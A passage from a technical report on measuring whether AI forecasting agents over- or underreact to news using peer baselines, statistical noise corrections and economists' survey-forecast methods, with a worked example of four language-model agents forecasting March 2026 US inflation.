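Suppose λ has a variance of 1 and each peer's noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. The news contributes 0.55², or 0.3025, to the variance of the peer mean. Each peer's noise has a variance of 0.25, and averaging two peers halves it to 0.125. The reliability is therefore 0.3025/0.4275, or 0.71, and the slope falls from 1.27 to about 0.90. The evaluator would conclude that the system reacts 10% less than its peers when it reacts 27% more.

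The same thing happens to the peers when the evaluator judges them in turn. The peer with a responsiveness of 0.6 gets a slope of 0.74, and the one with 0.5 gets 0.59. All three forecasters seem to react less than the others, which is impossible and a sign that noise has distorted the comparison.

With AI systems, the evaluator can reduce the noise by running each peer several times on the same evidence and averaging its revisions.

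| Runs per peer | Measured slope |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 1.22 |
| 25 | 1.25 |
| No noise | 1.27 |

Five runs per peer are enough to put the system's estimated slope on the correct side of 1, and 25 almost eliminate the error. Rerunning the evaluated system makes the estimate more precise but doesn't change its expected value. With 100 separate events and 25 runs per peer, the standard error is about 0.09 if the system runs once and 0.02 if it also runs 25 times, assuming its noise is the same size as the peers'.

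The evaluator can also leave the peer mean noisy and correct the slope afterwards. The spread between a peer's runs can be used to estimate its noise, and from that the reliability. Dividing the slope of 0.90 by the reliability of 0.71 brings it back to 1.27.

Both methods deal only with noise that changes from run to run, but a model may also misread a news story the same way every time. If such misreadings accounted for half of each peer's noise variance in the example, averaging 25 runs would raise the slope only to 1.05. The spread between runs would not reflect these errors either, so a correction based on it would be too small.

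### Using one peer to correct for another's noise

Another way to deal with noise is to use one peer as an instrument for the other. An instrument is a second measurement that is related to the first only through the quantity of interest, which in this case is the news. Let P be the peer with a responsiveness of 0.5 and Q the one with 0.6. The evaluator compares how strongly the system's revisions move with Q's and how strongly P's do:

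β system / β P = cov(system, Q) / cov(P, Q) = (0.7 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6) = 1.40

The noise drops out because each forecaster's errors are unrelated to those of the other two. Swapping P and Q gives the system's responsiveness relative to Q, which is 1.17. To compare the system with both peers, the evaluator can invert the ratios. P is 0.714 times as responsive as the system, and Q is 0.857 times as responsive. These average 0.786, and 1/0.786 gives the correct value of 1.27 for the system's responsiveness relative to the peers' average.

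This method works even if a peer repeats its misreadings from run to run, as long as the other forecasters don't share them, but it makes the estimate less precise. With one run per forecaster and 100 events, the estimate of 1.40 has a standard error of about 0.22.

Researchers who run experiments on people have a similar problem, because a person may answer the same question differently on different days. *Experimenting with Measurement Error* (2019) develops techniques for handling it and applies them to repeated surveys of students at the California Institute of Technology. The results of three classic experiments changed substantially once the analysis accounted for measurement error.

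Earth scientists use nearly the same algebra as in the example with P and Q when they have three imperfect measurements of something and no perfect one. They call the method triple collocation. *Assimilation of the SCATSAR-SWI with SURFEX* (2020), a study of soil moisture in Austria, models each measurement as a constant, plus a multiple of the true value, plus an error. These terms correspond to drift, responsiveness times the ideal revision, and noise. *Exploitation of error correlation in a large analysis validation* (2021) explains that the method treats one dataset as the reference and calibrates the other two against it. The method can't show whether the reference has the correct scale, just as a peer baseline can't show whether the peers respond correctly.

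The method also needs measurements that vary together. In the Austrian study, the three datasets had no significant correlation at many locations in the deeper soil layers. The same would happen with forecasters if the chosen news hardly mattered to the questions. The covariance between P and Q would then be close to zero, and dividing by it would give very unstable results.

The hardest requirement to meet is that errors be independent. *Distilling deep optical flow stereo methods to retrieve dense three-dimensional wind fields* (2026) applies triple collocation to wind measurements from two satellite methods and from weather balloons. It excludes ERA5, a widely used reconstruction of past weather, because ERA5 incorporates satellite winds and balloon readings. A forecaster that averages other systems' forecasts would be an unsuitable peer for the same reason. Even the two satellite methods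 are not fully independent, since they track the same clouds and moisture in the same images.

AI systems that read the same articles may make the same mistakes. If the errors of P and Q had a correlation of 0.4, while the system's errors remained independent of both, the estimate of 1.40 would fall to 1.05. Using two runs of one model as P and Q is riskier, because the model may repeat the same misreading in both.

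### Matching and fixed effects

Equal weights are a reasonable default, but an evaluator may think some peers make better comparisons than others. The evaluator could then match on the starting forecast, comparing a system that was at 40% with the peer nearest to 40%, or with all peers within five points of it. Matched forecasts can rise or fall by about the same amount, so their revisions can be compared in percentage points as well as in log-odds. Matching assumes that forecasters with the same starting forecast should revise by the same amount, which can be wrong if one has much more evidence behind its 40% than the other. Matching also leaves fewer peers to average, which makes the baseline noisier.

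Another option is to fit a model with fixed effects, which are separate constants for each forecaster and each event:

revision = forecaster effect + event effect + error

The event effect is how much the group moved, and the forecaster effect is how far one forecaster tends to be above or below the group. *Causal Models for Longitudinal and Panel Data* notes that a model with effects like these doesn't require data in time order. It works for shoppers and the products they buy, for example, so it can also work for forecasters and news events. The model is useful when some forecasters miss some events, because it adjusts for which events each forecaster answered.

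When economists use fixed effects to study a policy, they make the parallel trends assumption, which is that places with and without the policy would otherwise have changed by the same amount on average. For revisions, the equivalent assumption is that all forecasters respond equally to news, which is what the evaluator wants to test. For the four events in the earlier table, the model would put the system's effect 0.05 above its peers' average, which is again just the drift. The system's stronger response to news would remain in the errors, which would be positive after good news and negative after bad news.

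### Weights fitted to past revisions

Synthetic control, the method Abadie describes, chooses weights for the peers by how well they reproduce the past:

baseline = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

The peers' weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. The evaluator picks the weights that bring the baseline closest to the system's revisions over a set of earlier events, then uses them to predict the system's next revision. Equal weights give the ordinary peer mean, and putting all the weight on one peer matches the system to that peer alone.

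Abadie's main example is the effect of German reunification in 1990 on West Germany's economy. In the decade before, West Germany's GDP per head averaged $15,809. The average for 16 other industrialised countries was $13,669, and Austria, the most similar single country, had $14,817. A weighted combination of Austria (42%), the United States (22%), Japan (16%), Switzerland (11%) and the Netherlands (9%) came to $15,802. It also followed West Germany's growth closely over the three decades before 1990, so Abadie could use it to estimate what would have happened without reunification.

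Synthetic control's close fit is a drawback for measuring a system's usual responsiveness, because the baseline reproduces the error that the evaluator is looking for. Suppose a system with a responsiveness of 0.7 has two peers, with 0.5 and 1.3. The plain average is 0.9, so the system's relative responsiveness is 0.78. Synthetic control would give three quarters of the weight to the first peer and a quarter to the second, for a baseline of 0.7. The system would then match its baseline, although it still moves 30% less than it should.

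Synthetic control is better suited to detecting change. If a developer updates the system, the evaluator can fit the weights to revisions from before the update and check whether a gap appears afterwards. Because the fitting uses only earlier data, the evaluator can publish the weights in advance, which rules out adjusting them later to get a particular result.

The method needs a good fit, and Abadie advises against using it without one. For example, no weighted average of the original peers, at 0.5 and 0.6, can reach 0.7. A fit can also be good by luck. With many peers and few past events, some combination of peers will match the system's noise along with its response to news, and that match won't last.

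To judge whether a gap is unusually large, the evaluator can repeat the procedure for each peer, as if that peer were the system that had changed, and rank the real gap among the resulting gaps. With two peers, the smallest possible p-value is 1/3, and a p-value of 0.05 requires at least nineteen peers.

### Estimating everything together

A common-factor model uses the equation r = βλ + b + u to estimate every forecaster's β and every event's λ together, based on how the revisions vary together. The data don't determine the scale of β and λ, so the evaluator has to set it, for example by making the average β equal to 1. With three forecasters, the estimates of β come from the same covariances as in triple collocation. With more than three, the model can give less weight to the noisy ones. The fixed-effects model is the special case in which every β is the same.

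In *Causal Inference Using Factor Models*, Bai and Wang (2026) use a model of this type to study policies that change how strongly a place responds to shocks that many places share. They treat that change as the policy's effect, and their reanalysis of German reunification broadly agreed with synthetic control. An evaluator could study a software update in the same way, by estimating β before and after it. With enough events in both periods, this would show whether the system had become more or less responsive. It wouldn't explain the system's behaviour on a particular day, because Bai and Wang's method can't isolate the part of an effect that is unique to one unit at one date.

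The model can also include more than one factor. A system might respond strongly to opinion polls and weakly to economic data. It would then have two values of β, and a single slope would hide the difference. Estimating each additional factor requires more forecasters and more events.

The model's factors represent whatever moved the forecasters together, whether or not it should have, and this is true however many factors the model has. Juodis and Kučinskas note that moods shared by a group of forecasters become part of the common factors. If every system took an unfounded rumour seriously, λ for that event would be large, and a system that ignored the rumour would seem to have underreacted.

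## Worked example: four AI agents forecast US inflation in April 2026

In early April 2026, four AI agents estimated the same US inflation figure every hour. Their published estimates are enough to calculate a peer baseline for one event. The government released the figure on April 10, so an evaluator can also compare the results with the actual figure.

### Four agents and one prompt

The agents were part of LiveMacroEval, the benchmark used in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* Its sixteen indicators include economic growth, consumer prices, employment and home sales. The agents start estimating each figure in the last week of the month it describes. The main evaluation ran for six months with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-80B.

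All four agents received the same prompt, which defined each indicator and told the agent to search the web for new information and update its prediction. Each agent chose its own searches. The prompt did not include the agent's earlier estimates, so a revision in these data is the difference between two fresh forecasts, and the agent may not have known the estimate it was revising.

The researchers compared the agents with the consensus of professional economists surveyed by Bloomberg. Their main score gives more weight to indicators that have moved the stock market more. The consensus scores 0 on this measure, and GPT-5 roughly tied with it at +0.004. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B scored about −0.03, and Qwen3-80B scored −0.12.

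The AI models were weak at forecasting inflation. A simulation bet $1 an hour on the February and March inflation figures at prices from the prediction market Polymarket. Following the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland's model would have earned 91.5%, while following GPT-5 would have lost 40% and following Claude Sonnet 4.5 72%.

The researchers also checked whether the agents were copying published forecasts, which would have made them poor peers for one another, and found no evidence of it. For inflation and economic growth, the agents' daily revisions had a median absolute correlation of only 0.11 with those of the economists and the Federal Reserve banks.

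### The news on April 8

The agents forecast the rise in US consumer prices over the year to March. The annual rate had been 2.4% in February. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, and oil prices soared. Horsley (2026), in *Inflation surges to highest level in nearly 2 years as energy costs spike*, reports that gasoline rose by more than a dollar a gallon in March. The official inflation rate for March was 3.3%, and gasoline accounted for nearly three quarters of that month's increase in prices.

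Two days before that release, the US Energy Information Administration published its weekly petroleum report. Gasoline stocks had fallen by 1.6 million barrels, more than the expected 1.4 million, which suggested that supplies were a little tighter than analysts had thought. That afternoon, the Federal Reserve published the *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) from the March meeting on interest rates. The central bank's staff had raised their inflation forecast for the year slightly and saw somewhat more risk of high inflation.

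GPT-5's estimates rose that day from about 2.7% to about 3%, and the researchers link the rise to these two publications. Gasoline makes up about 2.9% of the consumer price index, so a rise of 0.3 percentage points implies that the model raised its estimate of gasoline inflation by about 10 percentage points. The researchers consider this plausible because gasoline prices had risen 18.9% over the year.

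But their calculation shows only how far the gasoline estimate would have had to move, not that the news justified the move. Gasoline stocks differed from expectations by about 0.2 million barrels out of 239 million, or less than 0.1%. *US crude stocks rise, gasoline and distillate inventories fall, EIA says* (Hampton and McCartney, 2026) reports that crude oil stocks rose by 3.1 million barrels when analysts had expected 0.7 million, which points towards lower prices. The minutes described a meeting from three weeks earlier.

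Better evidence about March had been public for days. Econbrowser's *Anticipating April 10 (March CPI Release)* cites a March 31 estimate from the Cleveland bank's model that prices had risen 0.84% during the month, which corresponds to an annual rate of about 3.3%. In *U.S. CPI Preview*, dated April 8, Harrison (2026) puts the economists' consensus at 3.4% and notes that average pump prices had risen 27% in March.

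An agent that had already used this information had little reason to revise its forecast on April 8, but one still at 2.5% needed a large revision. For that agent, finding an old report on March gasoline prices would have been a better reason to revise than either of the day's publications.

### The four peer baselines

*Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* gives the median of each agent's hourly estimates from April 2 to 7 and its last estimate before the release. The study does not include peer baselines, so this report calculates them. Each agent's baseline is the mean of the other three agents' values (a leave-one-out mean), so GPT-5's is the average of 0.77, 0.10 and 0.05. The estimates are percentages, and the other columns are in percentage points.

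| Agent | Median, April 2–7 | Final estimate | Revision | Peer baseline | Gap | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.50 | 3.30 | +0.80 | +0.31 | +0.49 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.65 | 3.42 | +0.77 | +0.32 | +0.45 | +0.12 |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.10 | 3.20 | +0.10 | +0.54 | −0.44 | −0.10 |
| Qwen3-80B | 2.65 | 2.70 | +0.05 | +0.56 | −0.51 | −0.60 |

GPT-5 has the largest positive gap, so it appears to have overreacted the most, but its final estimate was exactly right. If it had revised by as much as its peers, its final estimate would have been 2.81%, about half a point too low.

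The result for Qwen3-235B is just as misleading. The model started closest to the right answer and finished only 0.10 points below it, yet it appears to have underreacted badly. If it had revised by the peer average, it would have forecast 3.64%, above the highest bank forecast Harrison lists, 3.50%.

Qwen3-80B updated too little, as the baseline indicates. It barely changed its forecast and missed by 0.60 points, whereas an update equal to the peer average would have brought its forecast to 3.21%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 overshot by 0.12 points, less than the 0.45 points its positive gap suggests.

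The errors come mainly from the different starting points. The four agents needed revisions of 0.80, 0.65, 0.20 and 0.65, in the order of the table, to reach 3.3%, but the peer baseline assumes that they all needed the same revision. Using the median of the peers' revisions instead of the mean would make the errors larger here. Two agents made large revisions and two made small ones, so the median of each agent's peers is a revision from the other pair. GPT-5's gap would grow to +0.70 and Qwen3-235B's to −0.67.

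### Two agents that started at 2.65%

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-80B had the same median before April 8, so an evaluator can compare them without adjusting for their starting points. Claude raised its median by 0.77 points and Qwen3-80B by 0.05. This is the most useful comparison in the data, but it shows only that the two agents updated by very different amounts. The gap of 0.72 points would be the same if inflation had come in at 2.7% and Claude had been wrong. Inflation actually came in 0.65 points above their shared starting point, which indicates that most of the error was Qwen3-80B's.

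The researchers think that Qwen3-80B was tracking core inflation, which excludes food and energy and was 2.6% in March. Its hourly estimates were very consistent, with the middle half lying within a range of 0.05 percentage points. The prompt had asked for inflation across all items, so if the researchers are right, the agent may have understood the news but estimated the wrong quantity, and more news about gasoline would not have helped.

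The two agents also differed more before April 8 than their medians show. The middle half of Claude's estimates spanned 0.25 points. In the betting simulation, Claude moved to the category for 2.8% or more on April 5, so it had started revising its forecast before the petroleum report and the minutes came out.

### Noise, other news and missing search records

Much more happened between April 2 and the morning of April 10 than two publications. Axios' *Oil prices plunge following U.S.-Iran ceasefire* (2026) reports that Brent crude, the global benchmark, fell about 13% on the evening of April 7. Cheaper oil in April could not change what drivers had paid in March, but an agent could easily have lowered its estimate anyway. GPT-5 made only about 0.3 points of its revision on April 8. If the evaluator used this figure instead of 0.80, GPT-5's revision would almost exactly match its baseline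 of 0.31, but its peers' revisions would still cover the longer period.

The final estimates are also noisy because each comes from a single hour. The middle half of GPT-5's estimates from April 2 to 7 covered 0.40 points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.3 if the estimates were normally distributed. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* also reports that the model's estimates before the release lay in a band around 2.6%. If the last estimate had been 2.6% instead of 3.3%, GPT-5's gap would have been −0.21, and it would have appeared to underreact. The researchers have released the hourly estimates, so an evaluator could reduce this noise by using a median for the end of the period as well as for the start.

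The researchers did not record the agents' searches, so we don't know what each agent read. They suggest that the agents differed in which public information they considered relevant, since all four could search the same web. But an agent that never found the March gasoline prices would have produced the same estimates as one that found them and ignored them, so we can't tell from the estimates whether an agent needs better searches or better judgement.

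The official figure is also an imperfect standard for judging the revisions. The economists' consensus was 3.4%, so an agent could have reasoned perfectly from the same evidence, reached 3.4%, and still missed by 0.1 points. Measured against the consensus, Claude's final estimate was the best of the four and GPT-5's was 0.10 points too low, so GPT-5 may have been slightly lucky to match the official figure exactly. But by either standard, the baseline is wrong about GPT-5, which had good reason to revise by much more than 0.31 points.

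A single event is also weak evidence of how an agent usually behaves. Qwen3-235B seemed to underreact in some cases and overreact in another. It made a small revision in April, and it kept its unemployment estimate at 3.9% for two months while the actual rate was 4.3% to 4.4%. But when oil prices jumped in early March, it raised its estimate of *February* inflation to at least 2.7%, although the war had started too late to have much effect on February prices. Actual February inflation was 2.4%.

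Other forecasts by Claude Sonnet 4.5 also suggest that it tends to overshoot. It once forecast economic growth of 4.24% when the consensus was 2.8% and the official figure was 1.4%. In a later test, in July and August 2026, its estimates differed from the consensus by an average of 0.97 times the typical historical surprise, while the official figures differed by 0.62 times. A team of agents built on the same model, in which one agent did research and another checked it independently, differed by 0.26 times and scored better (+0.020, against −0.080 for Sonnet 4.5 alone). These figures measure distance from the consensus rather than the size of revisions, so they support the April result only indirectly.

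### Three releases that all four agents missed

On three other releases, all four agents erred in the same direction. The table shows the monthly percentage change in each indicator and each agent's final estimate.

| | Durable goods orders, February | Industrial production, March | Retail sales, March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official figure | −1.4 | −0.5 | +1.7 |
| Economists' consensus | −1.2 | +0.1 | +1.4 |
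| GPT-5 | −0.50 | +0.30 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.25 | +0.19 | +0.60 |
| Qwen3-235B | +0.50 | +0.20 | +0.60 |
| Qwen3-80B | +0.89 | +0.15 | +0.60 |

According to the researchers, the agents stayed too close to recent trends and missed sharp reversals. If all four started near the trend and barely moved, each would have matched its peer baseline almost perfectly while underreacting. The published figures include only the final estimates for these releases, which isn't enough to confirm that this happened.

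Part of the error on industrial production was probably unavoidable, since the economists also expected growth. The agents could probably have done much better on retail sales, where the economists came within 0.3 points of the official figure. The researchers note that gasoline spending can move retail sales sharply, and gasoline prices had just had their historic rise. If the four agents were compared only with each other, GPT-5 would stand out for being 0.20 points below the others, even though the others were also 1.1 points too low.

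## Economists' methods for separating common news from individual error

Four agents and one inflation release are too little data to tell whether an agent usually reacts too strongly or only did so that week. Economists have records of many people forecasting the same quantities for years, and have developed several ways to judge each forecaster against the rest. Their main source is the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which about 40 forecasters give the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia new estimates of US growth, inflation, unemployment and other figures every quarter.

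### Subtracting the shared surprise

Davies and Lahiri (1995), in *A new framework for analyzing survey forecasts using three-dimensional panel data*, studied records in which many people forecast the same year, from several distances, over many years. Their framework divides each forecast error into three parts:

outcome − forecast = individual bias + common shock + individual noise

The bias is the constant part of a forecaster's error, such as a habit of overestimating growth by half a percentage point. The common shock is the effect of later events that nobody could foresee, and it adds the same amount to everyone's error. The noise is the rest of each forecaster's error.

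The dock strike that threw off ten forecasts of economic growth in an earlier example is a common shock. The table shows three forecasters' errors, in percentage points, with and without the strike.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Error if a strike holds growth to 1.6% | Error if growth is 2.5% | Error minus the average error, in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.2% | −0.6 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| B | 2.4% | −0.8 | +0.1 | 0 |
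| C | 2.6% | −1.0 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Average | 2.4% | −0.8 | +0.1 | 0 |

The last column is the same in both cases because the outcome is part of every error, so it cancels when an evaluator subtracts the average error. The result is the average forecast minus the forecaster's own, which the evaluator can calculate before the quarter begins. The subtraction keeps the strike from making all three forecasters look as if they had overreacted to good news, but it also removes any mistake that all three made. If the evidence had pointed to growth of 2.0%, all three would have been too optimistic, and the last column would still be the same.

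The same arithmetic works for revisions. If a forecaster predicts growth for one year in both March and April, the same bias is in both forecasts, so subtracting one from the other removes it. Averaging the differences over the panel then removes most of the noise and leaves an estimate of the news that arrived in between. Davies and Lahiri aimed, among other things, to measure such shocks month by month, and a peer baseline uses the average revision in much the same way.

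For a panel of AI systems, this method would measure each system's bias relative to the others, such as a tendency to forecast higher inflation than they do. Measuring a system's actual bias would also require data on outcomes, over enough periods for the surprises to average out. Like the fixed-effects model, the method would not measure how strongly each system responds to news, because it assumes that news affects every forecaster equally.

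### How long a forecaster stays different

Economists have two standard explanations for why well-informed people keep disagreeing after they have had time to see the same news. Under *sticky information*, people update only occasionally because following the news takes effort, and they keep their old forecasts between updates. Under *noisy information*, everyone updates every time, but each person has a slightly different and imperfect reading of the evidence. People know their readings are imperfect, so they move their forecasts only a fraction of the way towards them, and economists call this fraction the gain.

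Goldstein (2023), in *Tracking Inattention*, shows that one simple regression measures the key quantity in both theories. It relates a forecaster's deviation from the group average to its deviation in the previous round, when everyone was forecasting the same thing:

deviation now = constant + persistence × deviation before + noise

To see what the persistence means under noisy information, let G be the gain:

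own forecast now = (1 − G) × own forecast before + G × (evidence + own misreading)

average now = (1 − G) × average before + G × evidence

Subtracting the second line from the first gives:

deviation now = (1 − G) × deviation before + G × own misreading

The persistence is therefore 1 − G. Suppose a forecaster expects growth of 3% when the average forecast is 2%, and new evidence points to 4%. With a gain G of 0.5, the forecaster moves to 3.5% and the average to 3%, so the deviation shrinks from 1 point to 0.5.

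Sticky information gives the same result through a different mechanism. Suppose half of the forecasters update and the other half do nothing. The average again rises from 2% to 3%. Of the forecasters who were at 3%, half stay there and now match the average, while the other half move to 4%, one point above it. Their average deviation is again 0.5, so persistence equals the share of forecasters who did not update.

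This calculation doesn't use the outcome, so the persistence is still 0.5 if growth turns out to be 1%. Misleading evidence doesn't change it either, as long as everyone saw it, because it moves the individual's forecast and the average in the same way.

*Biased Surveys* (Gemmi and Valchev, 2023) applied Goldstein's approach to the Survey of Professional Forecasters and found an average gain of 0.5, so about half of a forecaster's deviation from the average forecast remains a quarter later. Regressing the average forecast's errors on its revisions had implied a gain of 0.75. That regression gives a higher figure because when a misleading statistic makes everyone raise their forecasts, the outcome falls short, which looks like overreaction and hides some of the underreaction. Goldstein also finds more inattention than earlier studies did.

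The regression alone can't distinguish between the theories, but the share of unchanged forecasts helps. If sticky information were the whole explanation, a persistence of 0.5 would mean that half the panel left its forecasts unchanged each quarter. In Gemmi and Valchev's data, the share that made no meaningful revision was at most 18% (for unemployment) and only 2% for economic growth. Most of the persistence must therefore come from forecasters who updated, but only part of the way.

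With AI systems, the regression would measure how quickly a system's earlier disagreements with its peers fade. High persistence isn't necessarily a mistake, because the right gain depends on the forecaster's evidence. A gain of 0.5 is ideal if that evidence justifies moving halfway, but too high if it justifies moving only 40% of the way. Goldstein notes that the estimate can also reflect a mixture of limited information and behavioural errors.

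A language model that consistently misunderstands a question may always differ from the average forecast, as Qwen3-80B might have done if it was forecasting core instead of headline inflation. That would look like extreme inattention unless the estimate includes a separate constant for each language model. Random variation between runs makes deviations look less persistent than they are. If half of the variance in the earlier deviations is random, a true persistence of 0.8 will be estimated as 0.4, so the evaluator should average several runs first.

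This regression can reveal little with a panel as small as the four agents that estimated inflation in April 2026. Their deviations from the group average before April 8 have almost no relationship to their deviations in the final estimates, with a persistence of −0.01. GPT-5 went from the lowest estimate to the second highest. This would make sense if the agents started afresh each hour without seeing their earlier estimates. But with only four agents, the standard error is about 0.9, so the data are also compatible with a persistence of 0.5.

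Low disagreement can also be misleading. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) notes that analysts disagree when some have newer information than others, but can converge on similar long-run expectations once everyone's information is old. AI systems that all rely on their training data, or on the same outdated search results, could therefore agree closely while knowing little about the present. Providers of financial forecasts already guard against this; LSEG's SmartEstimate, for example, excludes stale forecasts and gives more weight to recent ones. An evaluator of AI systems could record the date of the newest source each system used and leave out peers that had not found the news.

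### Measuring noise without outcomes

Juodis and Kučinskas reject Davies and Lahiri's assumptions because leading theories of expectations contradict them. Under noisy information, for instance, people with different gains respond differently to a common shock. They get another imperfect look at the economy each round, so even those with lower gains gradually catch up. The table shows how much of a shock has entered two people's forecasts, compared with the forecast of someone who could see the economy perfectly.

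| Rounds of forecasts since the shock | Gain of 0.5 | Gain of 0.8 | Second divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 1.60 |
| 2 | 75% | 96% | 1.28 |
| 3 | 88% | 99% | 1.13 |

Comparisons with a peer baseline can also depend on when the evaluator measures responsiveness. The same AI system could look 60% more responsive than a peer just after the news, but only 13% more responsive two rounds later.

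The argument for common factors applies beyond this example. In most economic theories, inflation is the combined result of many past shocks, such as changes in oil prices. Forecasters react to those shocks, perhaps too much to some and too little to others. Each forecast is then the sum of a constant specific to the forecaster, the forecaster's reactions to the shared shocks, which are the common factors, and noise. Juodis and Kučinskas know of no prominent theory of expectations that lacks this structure.

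They use it to extract the noise. In the simplest version, they regress each person's forecasts on the group average and its recent past values:

own forecast = constant + a × average now + b × average last round + … + noise

The coefficients allow for people who react more strongly or more slowly than the group. The noise is whatever the average and its past values don't explain. A more elaborate version estimates several common factors instead of using the average, and neither version requires data on outcomes.

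Juodis and Kučinskas applied both to about fifty years of inflation forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. One to three factors described the forecasts well. The noise typically had a standard deviation of 0.6 to 1.1 percentage points, compared with about 1.7 for one person's forecasts over time. They then used outcomes to divide the average squared forecast error into bias, noise and surprises nobody could have predicted. Noise accounted for roughly 10% to 30% of the total. For inflation in the current quarter and the next two, each of the three parts was around a third. Further ahead, noise was a smaller share and bias was more than half, partly because the procedure chose more common factors for those forecasts, which left less variation to count as noise.

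Noise also explains much of the advantage of averaging forecasts. For next quarter's inflation, the group average had less than half the mean squared error of the typical individual, with 62% of the improvement coming from cancelling noise and the rest from cancelling bias.

Unexplained variation might reflect knowledge that nobody else in the group has. Juodis and Kučinskas tested this by checking whether each person's noise predicted actual inflation. It did for only about 2% to 5% of forecasters, no more than chance would produce. An evaluator should repeat this test with AI systems, because one system may find a decisive document that its peers miss. In the Gulf of America question, only one run noticed the fixed map images. This gave it a good reason to forecast far from the others, but a model of common factors would have classified its insight as noise.

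An evaluator can also divide an AI system's noise into two parts by running the system repeatedly on the same evidence. Economists can't do this with people, who can't forget their earlier forecast and start again. Suppose the noise in a system's revisions has a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds, but repeated runs on the same evidence have a standard deviation of only 0.3. Variances add, so the remaining part has a standard deviation of √(0.5² − 0.3²), or 0.4. That part would include misreadings the system makes on every run and any information that only it found.

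Juodis and Kučinskas recommend statistical algorithms over human judgement partly because an algorithm always gives the same output for the same inputs, which language models often don't do. A panel of language models may also be too small for this method. Their study used only dates with at least twenty forecasters and only people who had made at least twenty forecasts, while the inflation example had four agents.

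### Individuals who overreact and an average that underreacts

Averaging forecasts reduces noise, but it can also reverse the apparent direction of an error. *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* examined 22 series of forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters and a similar survey of financial institutions. It regressed forecast errors on forecast revisions and usually found signs that individuals overreacted to news, while the average of those same individuals' forecasts underreacted.

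Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2018) give the clearest explanation in *Over-reaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, an earlier version of the study. Each forecaster overreacts to its own information but does not react to information that only others have.

Suppose three forecasters all expect growth of 2%, and each then finds a different clue about the true figure. The clues are right on average but individually unreliable, so the ideal response is to move 40% of the way towards the clue. The forecasters move 60% of the way, so their responsiveness is 1.5 times the ideal, an overreaction of 50%. The published study also estimated an overreaction of about 50%.

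| Forecaster | Clue | Ideal forecast | Actual forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 3.2% | 3.8% |
| B | 3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| C | 1% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| Average | 3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |

Each forecaster has moved too far given what they know. But someone who had seen all three clues should forecast 2.67%, because averaging the clues partly cancels their errors and makes them more reliable than any single clue. The average forecast, 2.6%, is therefore slightly too low. With thirty forecasters and the same average clue, the combined evidence would be stronger and the ideal forecast from it would be 2.95%. The average forecast would still be 2.6%, because no forecaster has seen all of that evidence.

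The average therefore contains information from every clue but gives it only the weight that individuals gave to single clues, which no rational forecaster would do. Telling the three forecasters to react more strongly because their average underreacts would make each of them worse. If A moved all the way to its clue, it would forecast 5% when its evidence justifies 3.2%. An evaluator could instead leave the individual forecasts alone and move the average further from its starting point.

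Comparing successive revisions is another way to look for the pattern, and it doesn't require knowing the outcomes. Bürgi and Ortiz (2022) find that after an individual professional forecaster revises upwards, the next revision tends to be downwards, as if to correct an overshoot. The average forecast, however, tends to rise again after a rise. An evaluator could run the same check on individual AI systems and on their average forecast.

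Economists disagree about why individual forecasters overreact. Bordalo and colleagues think that people overestimate the chances of outcomes that the latest news has made more likely. Gemmi and Valchev argue that professional forecasters compete for attention and exaggerate what sets them apart. They find neither overreaction nor underreaction in the Federal Reserve's internal forecasts, which stay confidential for five years, so the staff who make them have little reason to stand out. A developer who tunes an AI system to win a tournament with a single prize could produce a similar bias, even though the system has no clients to impress.

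Sung (2025), in *Macroeconomic Expectations and Cognitive Noise*, attributes both patterns to limits on attention and memory. Limited attention makes people discount new information, which slows the average forecast's response to news. Imperfect memory leaves them unsure of what they knew before, so each person gives the latest reading more weight. Eight of the nine US series in the study showed both patterns. An evaluator could easily test this explanation on an AI agent by running it with and without its earlier notes. If the notes reduced its overreaction, poor memory would probably be part of the cause.

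Noise may also account for some of the apparent overreaction by individuals. A random error that makes a forecast too high enlarges the upward revision and also makes the outcome fall short, just as overreaction would. Juodis and Kučinskas calculate that this could explain the result for inflation only if most of the noise they found came from errors in reporting beliefs, rather than from the beliefs themselves, which they consider unlikely for people. Noise is a more serious concern for language models, because their answers vary from run to run. Suppose a system makes perfect revisions with a standard deviation of 1, but each forecast also has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Regressing its forecast errors on its revisions would give a coefficient of −0.17, which implies a responsiveness of 1.2 even though the system doesn't overreact. Averaging its runs before fitting the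 regression would remove most of this effect.

Private clues can be just as misleading when an evaluator compares revisions directly. Suppose A had made the ideal revision of 1.2 points in response to its clue, while B and C had still overreacted to theirs. B's revision was +0.6 and C's was −0.6, so A's peer baseline would be zero. A would seem to have revised its forecast without any news, although only its revision was right. If all three had received A's clue, B and C would each have moved by 1.8 points, and the evaluator would have correctly found that A was two thirds as responsive as its peers.

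## Forecasters who receive the same public news

Economists can partly avoid the problem of private clues by studying news that every forecaster saw and whose content can be measured. For example, many listed companies publish "guidance", their own estimate of the current quarter's earnings, before they report the actual figure, and financial analysts then revise their existing forecasts. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneous overreaction in expectation formation*, collected 110,895 pairs of forecasts, one from before the guidance and one from after it. The forecasts came from 6,987 analysts and covered 3,226 firms between 1994 and 2017.

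### One company's guidance, many surprises

Analysts who receive the same company guidance are surprised by different amounts if they expected different earnings. If a company predicts earnings of $1.00 a share, that is good news to an analyst who expected $0.90 and bad news to one who expected $1.05. They should revise in opposite directions, so the average of their revisions would be a useless baseline for either. An evaluator could instead divide each analyst's revision by the gap between the guidance and that analyst's earlier forecast, then compare the resulting fractions.

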